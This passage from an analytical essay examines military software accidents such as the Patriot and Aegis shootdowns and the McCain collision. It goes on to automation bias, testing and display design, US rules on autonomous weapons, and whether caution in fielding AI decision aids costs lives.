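A report by GAO, the congressional auditor, provides evidence less affected by hindsight because its interviews took place before the shootdown. GAO found that crews in Aegis tests could work out the direction, timing and type of coming threats, partly because other aircraft left the area first. Operators who know what is coming have little trouble with a poor display, so these tests could miss display problems.

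The Patriot case is more mixed. Ding accepts that the ghost track near Karbala fits normal accidents theory. He points out that testers already knew Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that led to the Tornado's loss. But trainers had left the problem out of their courses, so poor training may also have contributed. In an earlier round of Patriot development, the Army went ahead with production even though tests had found major problems. Getting feedback sooner would not have helped much if nobody was willing to delay the programme.

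Ding's best accident case is the collision of the destroyer McCain. The Navy had modernised the ship's controls without consulting its own human-factors engineers. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. After the collision, the Navy discovered that crews disliked the digital throttles, which an earlier survey would probably have revealed. The captain had got used to the backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. Using that mode removed a safeguard, although high reliability researchers usually regard such local workarounds as a strength.

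Ding needs to compare his cases with software that caused no accident. He chose three cases in which something had gone wrong, and all three systems came from sequential "waterfall" development. Since that was the usual method for American military software, many systems that worked safely were probably developed the same way. All his cases are American, mainly because he had access to American records and interviewees.

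### Kessel Run's software in the Kabul airlift

Ding's fourth case, a success, is the planning tool the US Air Force used in August 2021 to assign arrival and departure slots at Kabul airport. The Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, had developed it in short cycles, with users constantly testing it. The unit had replaced a 2006 Lockheed Martin programme that still involved little contact with users a decade later.

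The evacuation moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days, and the US military directed 2,627 flights. That was more than the tool's designers had allowed for, and the tool began to load only intermittently. Kessel Run's engineers made several fixes within 12 hours. They rehearsed the changes on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers told them what the planners needed.

This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. The software did fail under load, and a planning mistake would have had different consequences from a wrong label in air defence. For example, an aircraft might have missed its refuelling and landed in a country that would not accept its passengers.

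One airlift is also too short to reveal a rare fault. If a fault caused accidents at the rate of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, two in about 41,000 sorties, the chance of at least one accident in the airlift's 2,627 flights would have been about 12%. Ding notes that the evidence for the safety benefits comes from a single mission, and he doubts that continuous releases suit nuclear command.

Frequent contact between programmers and users does not always prevent accidents either. Knight Capital ran its own order router and still suffered from a careless update. Ding's account best explains why known faults reach crews. His cases do not establish how far accidents would fall if development were faster.

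### Leveson's view of safety as control

Nancy Leveson, who argues for keeping nuclear systems simple, treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system. Each level, from the software up to the ministry that pays for it, should keep the level below within safe limits. Accidents happen when those limits are missing or nobody enforces them. Each controller, human or automated, also needs an accurate model of the system and feedback to keep it accurate.

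In her method, analysts examine each command before anyone uses it. They ask when it would be dangerous to give the command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. An analyst who asked these questions about the 2003 order to bring Patriot launchers "to ready" should have found that it would be dangerous when the battery was in automatic mode and a false missile track was on the screen. The analyst would not have needed to predict how two radars might create the track.

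This approach can include all three explanations. For example, an engineer who never hears from sailors lacks feedback, and so does a new watch team that nobody has told about a broken IFF system. The approach is so broad, however, that almost any accident looks like a failure of control afterwards. It is worth using only if it finds hazards that ordinary testing would miss, and finds them before an accident.

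### Training, practice and displays

Training can make operators less likely to follow wrong advice, but it may not help them notice problems the automation misses. The briefing in Skitka's flight simulation reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The West Point comparison could not isolate the effect of the cadets' training.

Kahn and colleagues, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend standards that users must meet before they operate an automated system. Their main example is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which owners can start using without an exam. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them an update with more prominent alerts, but gave drivers no training. The US road-safety regulator began investigating that update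 four months later.

The Tesla case shows that alerts can fail, but not that a qualification standard would work. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems. Sailors who move between ships with different software versions could do the same.

Practice with automation failures has a better basis in theory, because people in the complacency experiments stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied. Similar errors still occurred in tests after the Army added such practice to Patriot training, but there is no published measure of how many false labels crews caught before and after the change.

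An exercise could supply one. In the earlier probability model, an over-reliant crew with sound data caught 18% of false alarms. If training raised this to 50% and errors were independent, planting about 35 false labels before the training and 35 after it would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Planners would have to hide the false labels better than the Aegis testers hid their threats. They should also count how often crews rejected correct labels, because a crew that learned to reject everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.

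Displays that show the source, age and uncertainty of a track should make checking easier. Evidence, mostly from other fields, suggests that the kind of information matters. Separate software that rated each case seemed to help physicians. But a general instruction to verify had no effect on Skitka's students, and the excerpts CORA supplied with its own answers could mislead.

A useful display would therefore use evidence from outside the aid to show which tracks to doubt. It might show that a track's identity came from one radar and that its last IFF reply was four minutes old. But if another ship timestamped the report using a clock that was wrong, the display will give a precise but false age.

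### Testing the connections

Regression tests repeat old tests after a change, to make sure that the change has not broken something that used to work. For connected systems, this means testing the neighbours as well as the part that changed. Suppose ten systems all exchange data, and every new release needs a test with each of the other nine. The yearly number of tests is:

10 systems × 9 neighbours × releases per system

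Releasing once a year requires 90 tests a year, releasing monthly requires 1,080, and releasing weekly requires 4,680. The rapid revision Ding favours is therefore practical only if computers run most of the tests.

The need for testing is growing. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. If AI helps programmers write code faster, testers will have more changes to check.

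Nobody ran a controlled comparison of regression testing, so the case for it depends on failures that followed untested changes, such as Knight's loss and the 1990s exercise in which a modified system kept a friendly aircraft labelled hostile. In both cases, testing the changed system with the systems it connected to would have had a good chance of exposing the fault.

The Navy's network of shore laboratories goes further by connecting real combat systems. According to Foster and colleagues, the network can test unfinished software early enough for developers to correct a fault or find a way around it. A certification committee uses the results to advise the fleet, and works with another programme to tell crews about known limitations. According to Kevin Eyer, the Navy gave the Gettysburg's crew no such warning about serious IFF faults.

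These tests can find bad data, but they cannot show whether a crew would notice it. They are meant to show how the combat systems respond, so operators have little to do during them. Foster and colleagues also found that poor communication between the committee and the test staff had left some tests unrun.

The laboratories probably stop some faults before ships sail, but their effect on accidents is unknown. The Navy still had a fleet-wide IFF fault a quarter-century after the laboratories began work.

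### Alarms for degraded functions

Nuclear power stations have a similar problem when a digital system fails only partly and the control room still looks normal. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examines how such faults affect operators and provides guidelines for judging whether a control room's displays help staff detect and manage them. The researchers drew on experiments, plant experience and past failures, and analysed the possible faults of a digital system that controls the water supply to a plant's steam generators.

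A draft of the guidance appeared in 2010, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a revised version to its design-review guidelines in July 2020. The guidance is not legally binding because it is not part of a law, regulation, licence or order. Its approach would suit a warship, where an operator needs to know whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) system is working before deciding what a missing reply means.

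A simple alarm could have given the Gettysburg's crew that information. Take the illustrative rates used earlier, in which a healthy IFF system hides 2% of friendly replies and a faulty one hides 40%. Suppose the alarm sounds when at least two of the last ten aircraft that the ship knows to be friendly show no reply. The chance that it sounds is:

- Healthy system: 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1.6%
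- Faulty system: 1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.4 × 0.6<sup>9</sup> ≈ 95%

The crew would need another way to know that the ten aircraft were friendly, such as having watched them leave the carrier. The calculation also assumes that each reply fails independently. Even so, it suggests that a crew could detect a serious IFF fault from a single group of returning jets without understanding the cause.

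NORAD made a similar change in 1980, when it began displaying its outgoing messages. No comparison shows how many false alerts this prevented, but an alarm that signals a broken safeguard needs less evidence to justify its use than one that identifies an enemy, because it usually leads to a telephone call.

### Authority, reporting and release

High reliability research suggests giving people near the problem the authority to stop an operation. Someone must also use that authority in time, which no one in the Gettysburg's strike group did. After stopping the machine, people must still be able to recover, and the Ethiopian Airlines pilots could not. Exercises should therefore test how quickly someone gives the order to stop and what the crew can still control afterwards.

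The evidence for fault reporting is stronger, but a report achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Israeli recordings of Patriot's clock error received a slow and vague response, and the analyst's note about the school at Minab reportedly never reached commanders. A reporting system needs someone responsible for answering each report and a way to warn other users before a permanent fix is ready.

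Operators who report faults also need to be believed. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, because faulty accounting software wrongly showed that money was missing. The Post Office trusted the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. A sailor who reports that a new system is wrong may also be disbelieved if the programme office assumes that operators cause most problems.

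Certification before purchase would catch some faults while the buyer can still refuse the product. ARI proposes requiring AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before a contract award. The supplier would also document the training data, known failures and suitable uses. The buyer could then learn, for example, that a program was trained on images of one region and might fail in another.

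ARI's proposal is reasonable, but nobody has shown that such a certificate reduces military accidents. It could also share the weaknesses of the 1990s interoperability certificates, which testers could not enforce and which did not cover later equipment. A certificate would be more useful if it expired after a major update or a new connection.

Staged release means giving new software to a few units first, and to the rest only if it works. An acquisition expert quoted in *Machine Failing* thought the Navy should have tried the McCain's controls on smaller ships. Staged release limits the harm from a fault but leaves different versions in service together, as happened on Knight's servers. It therefore requires a test of the old and new versions side by side, and a way to restore the old version that still works after the surrounding data have changed.

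### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As the Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises it, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's intended limits must end the engagement or request input from the operator. A weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Senior officials must also review certain weapons.

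As of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the review, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense. Either none had qualified for review or some had received waivers, which the deputy defense secretary can grant for urgent military need. Legislative text in the ETO AGORA collection would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, including its reason and expected length.

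A decision aid can also fall outside the directive's main concern, because it may recommend a target without controlling a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring tools like Maven under closer review. It would also be difficult in practice, because one program may serve logistics, intelligence and targeting.

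President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, so new provisions may replace parts of the 2023 text. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace, and he asked in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations by AI decision aids (Gallego, 2026).

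Congress has considered firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review into law, require ways to intervene and take manual control, and require systems to record how they selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could be especially useful because near misses are far more common than shootdowns and reveal many of the same faults.

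Enforcement depends on having enough testers and supervisors. The Senate draft gives much of the work to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that GAO found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished.

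The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that helps personnel "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Kahn and colleagues also quote a provisional text of May 2025 from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which would have states detect, correct or mitigate the bias "as much as possible". The declaration is not legally binding, and neither clause sets a limit on acceptable error.

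ARI proposes an easier-to-measure legal requirement that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. An operator who already has a doubt can press a stop button in that time, but can't call another ship or consult a timetable. ARI would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, which could include Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the shootdowns. The exemption is understandable, since an incoming missile at 1,680 metres per second travels 8.4 km in five seconds.

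### Whether caution costs lives

Delays in delivering software can also kill people. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the missile that killed 28 people. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force who rejects "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. ARI, which wants stricter rules, accepts that AI can process more data than people can, speed up decisions and keep a weapon working when an enemy jams its communications.

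Suppose an aid would save two lives a month, and three more months of testing would remove a 5% chance of an airliner shootdown that kills 290 people, as the one in 1988 did. The delay would lead to six deaths and prevent an average of 0.05 × 290 = 14.5. If testing removed only a 1% chance, it would prevent an average of 2.9 deaths, and the delay would do more harm than good. The deaths caused and prevented would be equal if testing removed a chance of 6 / 290, or about 2%.

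Nobody can estimate these figures well for a new aid, and deaths are only part of the harm. Gallego warns that one accident could lead an ally to restrict American access to bases or airspace, and that an adversary might provoke an accident for that purpose. But an armed force that waits too long to adopt the aid could lose a battle in which it would have helped.

A commander can sometimes let crews use the aid only for information before allowing full use. If they did this during those three months and kept half the aid's benefit, the delay would lead to three additional deaths instead of six. Developers would also learn how the aid behaved with real data. Limited use works less well against drone swarms or ballistic missiles, where much of the benefit comes from acting faster than a person can.

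The objection is strongest against measures that delay a whole system, such as a long certification process during a war. It is a weak argument against a restart that takes 60 to 90 seconds, having a second technician check an installation, or warning the next watch that IFF is failing.
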